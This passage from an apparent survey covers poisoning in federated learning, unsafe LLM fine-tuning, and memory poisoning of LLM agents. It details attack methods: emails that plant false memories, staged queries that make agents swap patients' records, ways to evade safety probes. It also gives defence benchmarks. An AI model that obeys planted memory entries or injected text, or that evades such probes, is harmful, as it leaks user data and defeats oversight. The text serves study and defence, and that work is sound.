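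They prove an upper bound on the final model's error for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that root and client data come from the same distribution and that the loss has a single, well-curved minimum. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, so the theorem gives little assurance for the neural networks in the tests.

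### Compression footprints

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) proposes CRAFT, a method that looks for traces of poisoning in how an update compresses. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which introduces small errors. In CRAFT, the server decompresses each update and rescales every parameter by its median and typical spread across clients. It then compresses and decompresses the result again and records five numbers as the update's footprint: the relative error, the cosine between the versions before and after, the mean squared error, the change in the share of values near zero, and the compression ratio.

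The server next finds the tightest group of footprints that includes a majority of clients. A client's weight depends on its distance $r$ from the centre of that group, measured in units of the group's radius:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (2r)^4} .$$

A client at the edge of the group gets a weight of only 1/17. The final update is a weighted median of the original decompressed updates.

An attack that computes its update by a formula can leave a clear pattern. The small-shift attack sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ for each parameter $j$, so its values should all be roughly equal after the rescaling, whereas an honest client's values vary.

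Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on two image datasets and one of shopping records. All clients had similar data. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. The comparison included Krum, the median and Bulyan, but not FLAME, FoolsGold or FLTrust. All six attacks were untargeted, so the results don't show whether a backdoor leaves a footprint. The small-shift attack used $z = 1$, but the formula from the section on model poisoning gives a limit of about 0.67 for these numbers of clients, so a smaller shift would be a harder test.

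In another test with uneven data on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients' share of the total weight stayed below 2%, compared with 36% under plain averaging. But honest clients' footprints spread out as their data diverge, and Shome and Eiers don't claim the method works for strongly heterogeneous data. They also tested an attacker who knew the defence and adjusted the strength of a reversed update to do the most damage. This had little effect on CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The attacker did not try to imitate the irregularities of an honest update, though that would be the more obvious way to forge a footprint.

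### When the server sees only the sum

Every defence in this section needs information about individual updates, even if only their length, and secure aggregation hides that information. Clients could clip their own updates, but a malicious client would skip this step. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the server does not use secure aggregation.

Cryptographic proofs can restore some of the server's ability to screen updates. *RoFL* (2021) adds them to secure aggregation in three steps:

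1. Each client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the number inside, and the client can't change it later.
2. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed numbers respect a bound without revealing anything else about them.
3. The server rejects updates without a valid proof and combines the remaining commitments into a commitment to the sum, which it can open.

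For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client has to send 75 MB to prove a bound on the length of its update, 72 times the size of the plain update. Proving a bound on the largest single parameter takes 51 MB, but this bound is much looser, because an update that reaches the limit $B$ in all 262,000 parameters has a length of about $512B$. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) still describes a trade-off between strict guarantees and the computing load on clients.

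*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* has each client commit separately to its update, rescaled to a standard length, and to the update's original length. Clients also sign their commitments. A special kind of group signature can prevent one client from submitting several times, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has registered many clients. It is also difficult to protect privacy against a server that breaks the protocol. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that RoFL and another system, ACORN-detect, claimed this protection without a formal proof.

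Other systems divide the server's work among several machines. In *PRECAD* (2021), a client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. Together the servers can check whether the client clipped its update, without learning anything else about it. The client's privacy is protected only if the servers don't pool their shares. *SLVR* (2025) uses shared computation to check each update's length and then test the client's model on validation data from other clients. Its length limit is a multiple of the median length, while FLAME clips to the median itself. The validation test could expose an update that is short but lowers accuracy. A backdoor would still pass if none of the validation data contained its trigger.

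## How federated attacks and defences perform in tests

Papers that introduce an attack or a defence usually report good results for it, but each uses its own choice of data, opposing attacks or defences, and share of malicious clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* found that earlier work on untargeted attacks simulated 50 to 100 clients, had all of them take part in every round, and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach a 25% share.

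### How many phones an attacker can control

According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, an attacker could plausibly control at most 0.1% of the clients in a system of phones for data poisoning, and at most 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone's software to rewrite its updates. Both limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

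The argument for them is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked devices, or spread malware through a popular app, but would then have to evade Android's security services and keep up with frequent changes to the training code. Someone with that much control over other people's phones could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud. An insider at the company behind the app might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server as well, and then no aggregation rule would help.

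The paper tested these shares on handwritten characters (34,000 clients), CIFAR-10 photos (1,000 clients) and shopping records (5,000 clients), with 25 or 50 clients per round. The table shows the percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

| | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photos | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
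| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but some of the losses it reports are significant by its own standard. It argues that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82%, a loss of 3 to 7 points, would be significant for a commercial service. Its introduction gives a loss of 10 points on characters, while its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning on the same characters.

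The paper's accuracy figures also make plain averaging look safer than it is, because each one is the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a number such as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model as soon as the server selects one malicious client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, this happens about once every 200 rounds, so the low losses in accuracy mostly reflect how rarely the server selects a malicious client. Training on characters lasted 500 rounds, so the model could reach a good accuracy early on and be useless by the end. An operator who keeps old versions can go back to a good one, but the next malicious client will ruin that too.

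The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, attacks at the plausible shares of malicious clients reduced accuracy by at most one point on any of the three datasets, and in most settings the same held with 1% of clients malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. When a round has thousands of clients, clipping also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

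Limiting how many examples each client may use also helps against data poisoning, because more mislabelled examples produce a larger update. The training program on the phone can enforce this limit, since an attacker who only poisons data doesn't alter that program. With a limit of 100 times the average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust rules, but its effect on plain averaging still depended on the dataset.

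Some defences reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. With no attacker present but different data on each client, Krum reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 46.9%. Bulyan reduced it by 5.5 percentage points and the median by 2.4, while clipping and the trimmed mean did not reduce it.

None of these tests covers backdoors, which need fewer malicious clients. In the next-word test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, planted a backdoor. *Back to the Drawing Board* acknowledges that simple label flipping can insert one despite state-of-the-art defences.

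For groups of organisations, the paper tests only data poisoning, in which customers or patients supply false records, and finds no effect. It dismisses model poisoning because an attacker would have to control a bank's or hospital's professionally maintained systems for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract. This reasoning may be right for most such groups, but no experiment supports it.

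### Fake clients

The low shares also depend on keeping out fake clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the service does this, and argues that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares an author with that paper, accepts the assumption for Gboard and Siri but not for applications built on less secure third-party software, where an attacker can run many simulated phones on a single computer.

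Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target application with real data on it. Taking over 100 genuine clients then costs $10,000, while 100 fake ones cost $100. Fake clients have no data from which to estimate what honest updates look like, so they propose an attack in which the attacker takes over a few genuine clients, trains a diffusion model on their images, and gives the generated images to the fake clients.

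The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when about 20% of clients were malicious and the server used the median. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake, without data | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 genuine, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 genuine, 247 fake | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 genuine, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 genuine | $20,000 | 10.6% |

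A single genuine client was almost as useful to the attacker as 200, although it held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. The reported accuracy is again from the best round, so the final models may have been even worse. The prices are assumptions, and the total cost grows with the size of the system. To make up 20% of the clients in a system with a million honest ones, an attacker would need 250,000 fakes, which would cost $250,000 at the same price.

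*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents PoisonedFL, an attack that needs only fake clients and no data. Xie, Fang and Gong argue that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out by pushing a parameter up in one round and down in the next. They measured this on handwritten digits, with a trimmed mean on the server and one fake client for every five genuine ones. Under the earlier optimised attack by Fang and colleagues, about 10% of the malicious pushes changed direction from one round to the next during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

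PoisonedFL randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout. It checks whether the shared model is moving in these directions. If not, the server has probably filtered out the malicious updates, so the attacker sends smaller ones. Xie and colleagues report that this broke eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. FLDetector, which flags clients that behave inconsistently over time, was ineffective because the malicious clients behave very consistently. A new check for clients that always push in the same direction also failed when the attacker reversed a small random subset of its directions in each round.

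These results are consistent with the finding that clipping is enough when 0.1% of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* also found that robust rules perform poorly at the high shares of malicious clients their proofs allow. The disagreement is about whether an attacker can reach such a share. That depends on how a service checks who joins, so it can't be resolved by testing aggregation rules.

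### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Clients sent an update after a single local pass in one training method and after several in the other. The data were divided either evenly or so that each client had a different mix of classes. Each system had at most 50 clients, all of which took part in every round.

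The table shows percentages averaged over all attacks of each kind. With no attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on digits and 71.2% on photos. "Data poisoning" here includes attacks that also manipulate the update. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates that lie furthest out along it.

| Server's rule | Accuracy under model poisoning: digits | Photos | Success of data poisoning: digits | Photos |
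|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
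| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

Defences built for one kind of poisoning can help against the other. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were designed to withstand arbitrary updates but were among the best at stopping data poisoning. FLAME was designed against backdoors but also preserved accuracy fairly well under model poisoning. The median, however, preserved accuracy on photos but let more than half of the data-poisoning attempts succeed, and norm clipping hardly reduced their success. An operator who tests a defence only for accuracy could therefore choose one that does little against backdoors.

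Five of the robust rules in the table gave lower accuracy than plain averaging under model poisoning on digits. Krum and the trimmed mean also did worse than plain averaging in the tests by Baruch and colleagues.

FLTrust had the highest accuracy under model poisoning, but the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the most favourable case for FLTrust. When clients had different mixes of classes, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy under model poisoning, and the next best defences, DnC and norm clipping, averaged around 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ in this way.

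Crude attacks did surprisingly well. Sending random noise reduced accuracy on photos, averaged over defences, from 71.2% to 50.3%, and reversing the sign of honest updates reduced it to 54.2%. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it only to 70.1%. These averages can mislead because noise may ruin a model under a weak defence and do nothing under a good one, so an attack's score depends partly on how many weak defences the benchmark includes. When clients trained for several passes on evenly divided photos, accuracy was 73.9% under the Min-Max attack and about 74% without an attack. This supports the finding in *FedReview* that the attack is weak in realistic training.

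Whole triggers also succeeded more often than split ones in the benchmark, the opposite of what the original paper on distributed backdoors found. Averaged over all defences, whole triggers succeeded 73% of the time on digits and 74% on photos, compared with 40% and 63% for split triggers.

In a separate test on digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. Under model poisoning, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. But DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for most robust statistical rules.

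Bucketing, which averages small groups of updates before applying a robust rule, had the lowest accuracy under model poisoning, at 38.5% on digits and 41.1% on photos. This probably reflects its settings more than the defence itself, because it also reached only 48.4% on digits under data poisoning, where most other rules kept about 90%. FoolsGold could not run on photos because its settings did not suit them. A benchmark that fixes settings in advance may underrate defences that need careful tuning.

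The division of data is artificial too. To give clients different data, Zhang and colleagues drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. This varies how many photos of cats and aeroplanes each client has, but all the photos come from the same collection. Real clients also differ in their cameras, handwriting and error rates, so their honest updates may differ in ways these tests miss. The character dataset in *Back to the Drawing Board* is more realistic because it groups images by writer. But to get 34,000 clients, the researchers split each writer's data into ten parts, again with random proportions.

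### Language models

Several organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing language model. Sending billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so clients usually train a small adapter instead. In the most common method, LoRA, the original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and the adapted model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA ,$$

where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $B$ has 16 columns, the client trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These numbers form its update, and the server combines them as usual.

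Poisoning can make such a model unsafe without making it less useful. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with honest clients that trained on ordinary chat logs and malicious clients that trained on unsafe material. They then gave the models harmful requests and scored the safety of the replies. The table shows one set of results for Llama. Higher scores are better in every row.

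| Malicious clients | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by text patterns | 90.8 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| Safety by a judge model | 75.8 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Usefulness | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The lowest malicious share in this comparison was 20%, and most of the damage had already happened at that level, so the comparison doesn't show whether 1% would be harmless. Usefulness rose slightly.

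Older defences helped little. With 30% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum raised the judge's score from 14.8 to 20.6, and a trimmed mean lowered it to 11.4. With a different set of honest chat logs, all seven older defences in the comparison scored below plain averaging on this measure. When honest conversations vary widely, unsafe training can produce an update that does not look like an outlier.

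Tao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless adapter updates can still be told apart. Before federated training starts, they train a linear classifier, or probe, on labelled examples of both. The probe uses the changes to the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that an update is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight, and skips the round if nearly all of them look suspicious. With 30% of clients malicious, three versions of this defence brought the judge's score back to between 66.0 and 77.1, compared with 75.8 without an attack.

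These clients trained normally on harmful data. A client that writes its own update could evade the probe in several ways. The probe reads only the first layer, so the client could send honest values there and put the harmful changes in later layers. Two versions of the defence stop updating clients' weights after the early rounds because the probe becomes less reliable as the model changes. An attacker could therefore behave well until the updating stops. In the third version, each client trains a separate adapter used only for inspection, which a dishonest client could train on harmless data.

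Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, developed an attack that deliberately imitates honest adapter updates. It works in three steps:

1. The attacker observes updates from some honest clients and builds a graph of which features in them tend to vary together.
2. It trains a neural network to reproduce this graph and uses the result to generate a malicious update with similar correlations.
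3. It repeatedly adjusts the malicious update to increase the shared model's error, while keeping its distance and angle to other updates within limits that a server would accept.

The attack reduced the shared model's accuracy by up to 26% in tests where three language models, DistilBERT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, sorted news articles and questions by topic. Cai and colleagues report that the malicious updates stayed close enough to honest ones to evade defences based on distance or similarity.

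This doesn't refute the finding that harmful updates are separable, because the attack is meant to cause wrong classifications rather than unsafe answers. Its limits are also on distance and angle, while the probe detects patterns learned from labelled examples. An attacker who knew the probe could add its score as another limit in the third step, and a linear classifier is easy to optimise against. But the attacker also needs to see other clients' updates, which ordinary encryption between each client and the server would normally prevent.

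## How malicious content enters an agent's memory and changes later behaviour

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory just by emailing the agent's user, without taking part in training or sending anyone an update. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes three things that an outside attacker then needs. The agent has to write to its memory while working on an ordinary task, the new entry has to contain what the attacker wants, and the agent has to retrieve the entry in a later session and act on it.

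Suppose a stranger emails the office assistant's user to say that the Lebanese restaurant on Mill Street now takes bookings only through a new website, which the stranger controls. While summarising the inbox, the agent saves the website's address to memory. Three weeks later the user asks for a table, and the agent sends the team's names and a card number to the stranger's site. The attack fails if the agent saves nothing, if it saves only that an email about a restaurant arrived, or if other restaurant entries rank higher when the user asks.

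The same email could carry a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. A prompt injection normally works only while that text is in the model's context, but a memory entry can keep working long after the email has left the context. The attacker therefore needs only one successful write to memory.

### Four ways to write to memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, which differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

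In the simplest case, someone tells the agent to remember something. For example, a user says she is vegetarian and asks the agent to keep that in mind, and the agent stores it. A similar request can also work when it comes from a web page, because a language model receives the user's words and the page's text as one sequence, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. In a variant, the page contains an instruction to store something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes", which the user will probably do eventually.

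The second channel is a standing policy, a general rule telling the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. Developers often put such a rule in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation. An agent with this rule might read that the canteen will close in August and store the date without being asked. An attacker can exploit this with a false statement that sounds useful, or with an invented record of a successful past task, written in the format the agent uses for its own experiences.

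An agent may also write to memory when a session ends or becomes too long for the model to take in. The system has the model summarise the session and may store the summary. After a long discussion about a conference, for example, the summary might say that it will take place in Lisbon with a budget of €20,000. The model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can make a claim more likely to be included by repeating it across several documents, in the same or different words. The attacker can also choose a document's length so that the model writes the summary while the claim is still in its context.

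Finally, some agents save the steps of a finished task as a reusable procedure. For example, an agent that converted the dates in a sales sheet to draw a chart might save those steps and follow them again next month. If one of the steps came from an attacker's document, it is saved as part of the procedure. Procedures are an attractive target because the agent follows them as instructions instead of just using them as information, and later use can reinforce them.

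According to Dash and colleagues, most agents store whatever the model decides to save without checking it first, and they have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

### How often agents store and follow poisoned entries

To measure this, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent carries out a task, such as summarising a document, using material that contains the attacker's content. When the session ends, a judge model checks whether the agent's memory now holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the case counts towards the attack success rate, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response follows the poisoned entry. This second measure, the retrieval success rate, covers only cases in which the poisoned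 entry was stored, and it requires the agent to act on the entry as well as retrieve it.

The tests covered two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. The overall attack success rate was 50.46% and the retrieval success rate was 41.05%, but each figure is a simple average of two very different results. The table shows both measures, in percent, for the six classes of attack. OpenClaw does not turn tasks into procedures, so the last class doesn't apply to it.

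| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: then followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: then followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False but plausible fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Invented past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
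| Harmful step in a procedure | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

An attack does harm only if it passes both stages. Multiplying the two measures for each class and averaging the results gives about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes has features that help it remember useful things but also help an attacker. It has a looser rule for saving than OpenClaw, summarises after only 2,200 characters, and copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks something up only when the model calls a search tool.

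The exact figures may not hold for other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark also skips the tool call and gives the agent the content directly, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An agent in real use might get no such warning.

It is even easier to get malicious content into the memory of agents that save almost everything. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent malicious emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents, each running on four language models. One email said that a colleague's address had changed, so that the agent would later send the colleague's mail to the attacker. The agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time. The exceptions were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform what they read before saving it and sometimes lose the attacker's content. When the user later made an ordinary request, the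 attack took effect about 60% of the time on average.

Torres and colleagues also had the attacker tune the wording so that the system would retrieve the entry. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, but can take a public collection of office emails, find those on the same topic as the expected request, and rewrite the message until its vector is similar enough to theirs. In these experiments, the attacker used a different embedding model from the agents, but with two of the four language models, the systems still retrieved the poisoned entry 79% to 100% of the time.

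### What filters before storage can catch

Since poisoned entries arrive in text that the agent reads, an obvious defence is to scan that text with an existing prompt-injection filter. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The table shows the percentage of attacks each filter detected and the percentage of harmless texts it wrongly flagged. The first group of attacks includes both kinds of command and the repeated claims. The second group includes false facts, invented successes and harmful procedures.

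| Filter | Commands and repetition | Content that looks ordinary | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, performed best but still missed more than half of the second group. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for that group to 46.7%, but its false alarm rate also rose to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor in a similar way didn't help.

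A false fact can change an agent's behaviour without containing an instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a network document describes re-entering one's password at a certain website as the standard way to stay connected. A genuine document could contain the same sentence with a different address. Whether the entry is harmful depends on who runs the website, so a filter would need information from outside the text, such as a list of the company's own sites.

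Filters designed for memory can do better. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 cases, compared a range of defences on ten language models and three kinds of memory. They sorted the attacks into three levels:

1. A single entry is openly harmful, for example because it gives a false address for a company's software system.
2. The attacker spreads the content over several entries. One says that there are two systems, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address. The harm arises only when the agent retrieves them together.
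3. An entry stays dormant until a certain situation comes up. The example in the paper tells the agent to send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

Their measure is the percentage of cases in which the agent ended up giving the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Single entry | Split entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
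| Judge model before storage | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Combination of defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check almost eliminated single-entry attacks but failed to stop more than a fifth of the others. Gao and colleagues conclude that filters applied before storage miss some attacks by design, because they judge each entry by itself and before it is used.

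The figures support a weaker claim. The judge model prevented three quarters of the dormant attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It can catch such attacks because, as in the example, an instruction to copy financial reports to an outsider looks suspicious when it arrives, even if no report is due. Splitting the content across three entries disguises it better, since the first two remarks about the software systems may even be true, but one of the entries still has to contain the attacker's address.

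Splitting also has a drawback for the attacker, because the system must retrieve all the pieces at once. With filters before storage in place, 38.6% of split attacks failed because the system didn't retrieve every piece. When it did, the attack took effect 83.6% of the time. A preference for reliable sources did almost nothing against single entries but cut the success of split attacks by two thirds, probably because removing one piece is enough to stop a split attack.

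### Poisoning a memory that users share

Dash and colleagues assume that each agent has one user, who is honest. But some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that everyone benefits from a large stock of worked examples. A hospital's agent, for example, may use one staff member's question about laboratory results to help answer another's. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user poisons such a memory just by asking questions. An earlier attack, AgentPoison, required the attacker to be able to write to the memory directly.

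Each entry in these systems consists of a question and the agent's reasoning about it. For a new question, the system retrieves the three to five most similar entries and shows them to the model as examples to follow. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B. This requires entries that combine a normal question about A with reasoning that looks up B, and the agent has to produce that reasoning itself. The attacker gets it to do so gradually:

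1. The attacker asks a question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data are now stored under B. The agent accepts the claim, notes it as its first step of reasoning and looks up B. The system stores the question together with this reasoning.
2. The attacker repeats the question with a slightly shorter claim. The system retrieves the previous entry as an example, so the agent makes the same switch with less prompting.
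3. After several rounds, the claim has disappeared. The system now stores an ordinary question with reasoning that switches the patients.

When a doctor later asks about patient A, these entries are likely to be among the most similar, and the agent follows their example.

Dong and colleagues tested this on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The agents produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's own questions. For other users' questions about the same patient, product or subject, the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. This rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients in MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, to 98.9% for swapped products in a simulated web shop. Answers to unrelated questions stayed about as good, except in the question-answering agent, whose accuracy fell by ten points.

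The medical and question-answering agents stored every interaction. The shopping agent stored only those that satisfied the user, but this filter doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

The simplest version of the attack relies on users sharing a memory store, so an operator can prevent it by giving each user a separate one. The attacker would then have to take over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memories are common in existing agents and that hijacking an account is still easier than breaking into the memory system itself.

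### Competition from legitimate memories

An agent retrieves only a few entries from memory, so legitimate entries about the same subject can crowd out malicious ones. Dong and colleagues tested this by raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 while keeping the attacker's at 15. On MIMIC-III, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set of hospital records, where the attacker swapped medications instead of patients, it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in the web shop it hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so the agent can easily retrieve harmless entries about other patients instead of the malicious ones.

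In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall on a health-record agent. They used one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the misleading claim. In some tests the memory started empty, and in others it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim. The table shows the attack's success rate in percent.

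| Memory at the start | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62 | 53 |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38 | 27 |

The attacker asked two misleading questions in the first test and four in the others shown here. With six legitimate entries and three retrieved, GPT-4o-mini's result was almost the same whether the attacker asked two or four.

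The last row helps separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of showing the model correct examples. The system retrieved ten entries, which was the entire memory if it held only the six legitimate entries and four malicious ones. The attack then succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 62% when the model saw only malicious entries. This drop comes from the model also having correct examples to follow. The further drop to 6% comes from retrieval, because when the system retrieved only three entries, most were legitimate.

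Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, whose system may hold millions of records, but their attacker was weaker than the one in the original study. In their example, the second and last question still contains the claim about the two patients, which the original attack removes completely. Their system compared texts by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, so the leftover claim made a malicious entry less similar to a normal question.

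A malicious entry competes only with entries that resemble the victim's question, so counting all the records is also misleading. A hospital may have a million stored questions but only two, or none, about a certain patient. Rare inputs were a weak point in federated learning for the same reason.

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. The attacker adds malicious text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more.

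The table shows results for five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. The first column gives the percentage of runs in which the system stored at least part of the malicious content. The second gives the percentage of later tasks for which it retrieved some of that content, and the third gives the percentage in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the fourth column, another language model first improved the attacker's text through repeated trials with the same memory system. For the last column, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks came from all four areas.

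| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved later | Followed later | Followed, improved text | Followed, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

Four of the systems stored the content nearly every time, so most of the differences arose later. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti kept the attacker's full text, but its search returned short statements about how people and things are related, none of which included the malicious part. When a system retrieved malicious content, the agent usually ignored it. It followed the original text in about a quarter of such tasks, or about a seventh with Mem0.

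Improving the text helped the attacker mainly at this last stage. With Letta, the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. When an agent obeys a malicious entry, its record of that session can also produce a new entry with the same content. With A-MEM, such copies appeared in about 40% of the tasks with malicious retrievals before the improvement and 63% after it.

The harmless conversations weakened every attack, although the more mixed tasks also lowered the figures in the last column. Yang and colleagues ran the same mixed tasks without the conversations and found that adding the conversations still reduced attack success for every system. Letta had been the most vulnerable system under improved attacks, but no attacks on it succeeded after the harmless conversations, possibly because they affected what it copied into the small core memory that it supplies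 in every session.

An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still matter to a user who gives an agent many tasks. With Memora and a full memory, the agent followed the attacker in 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs.

### Attacks on deployed products

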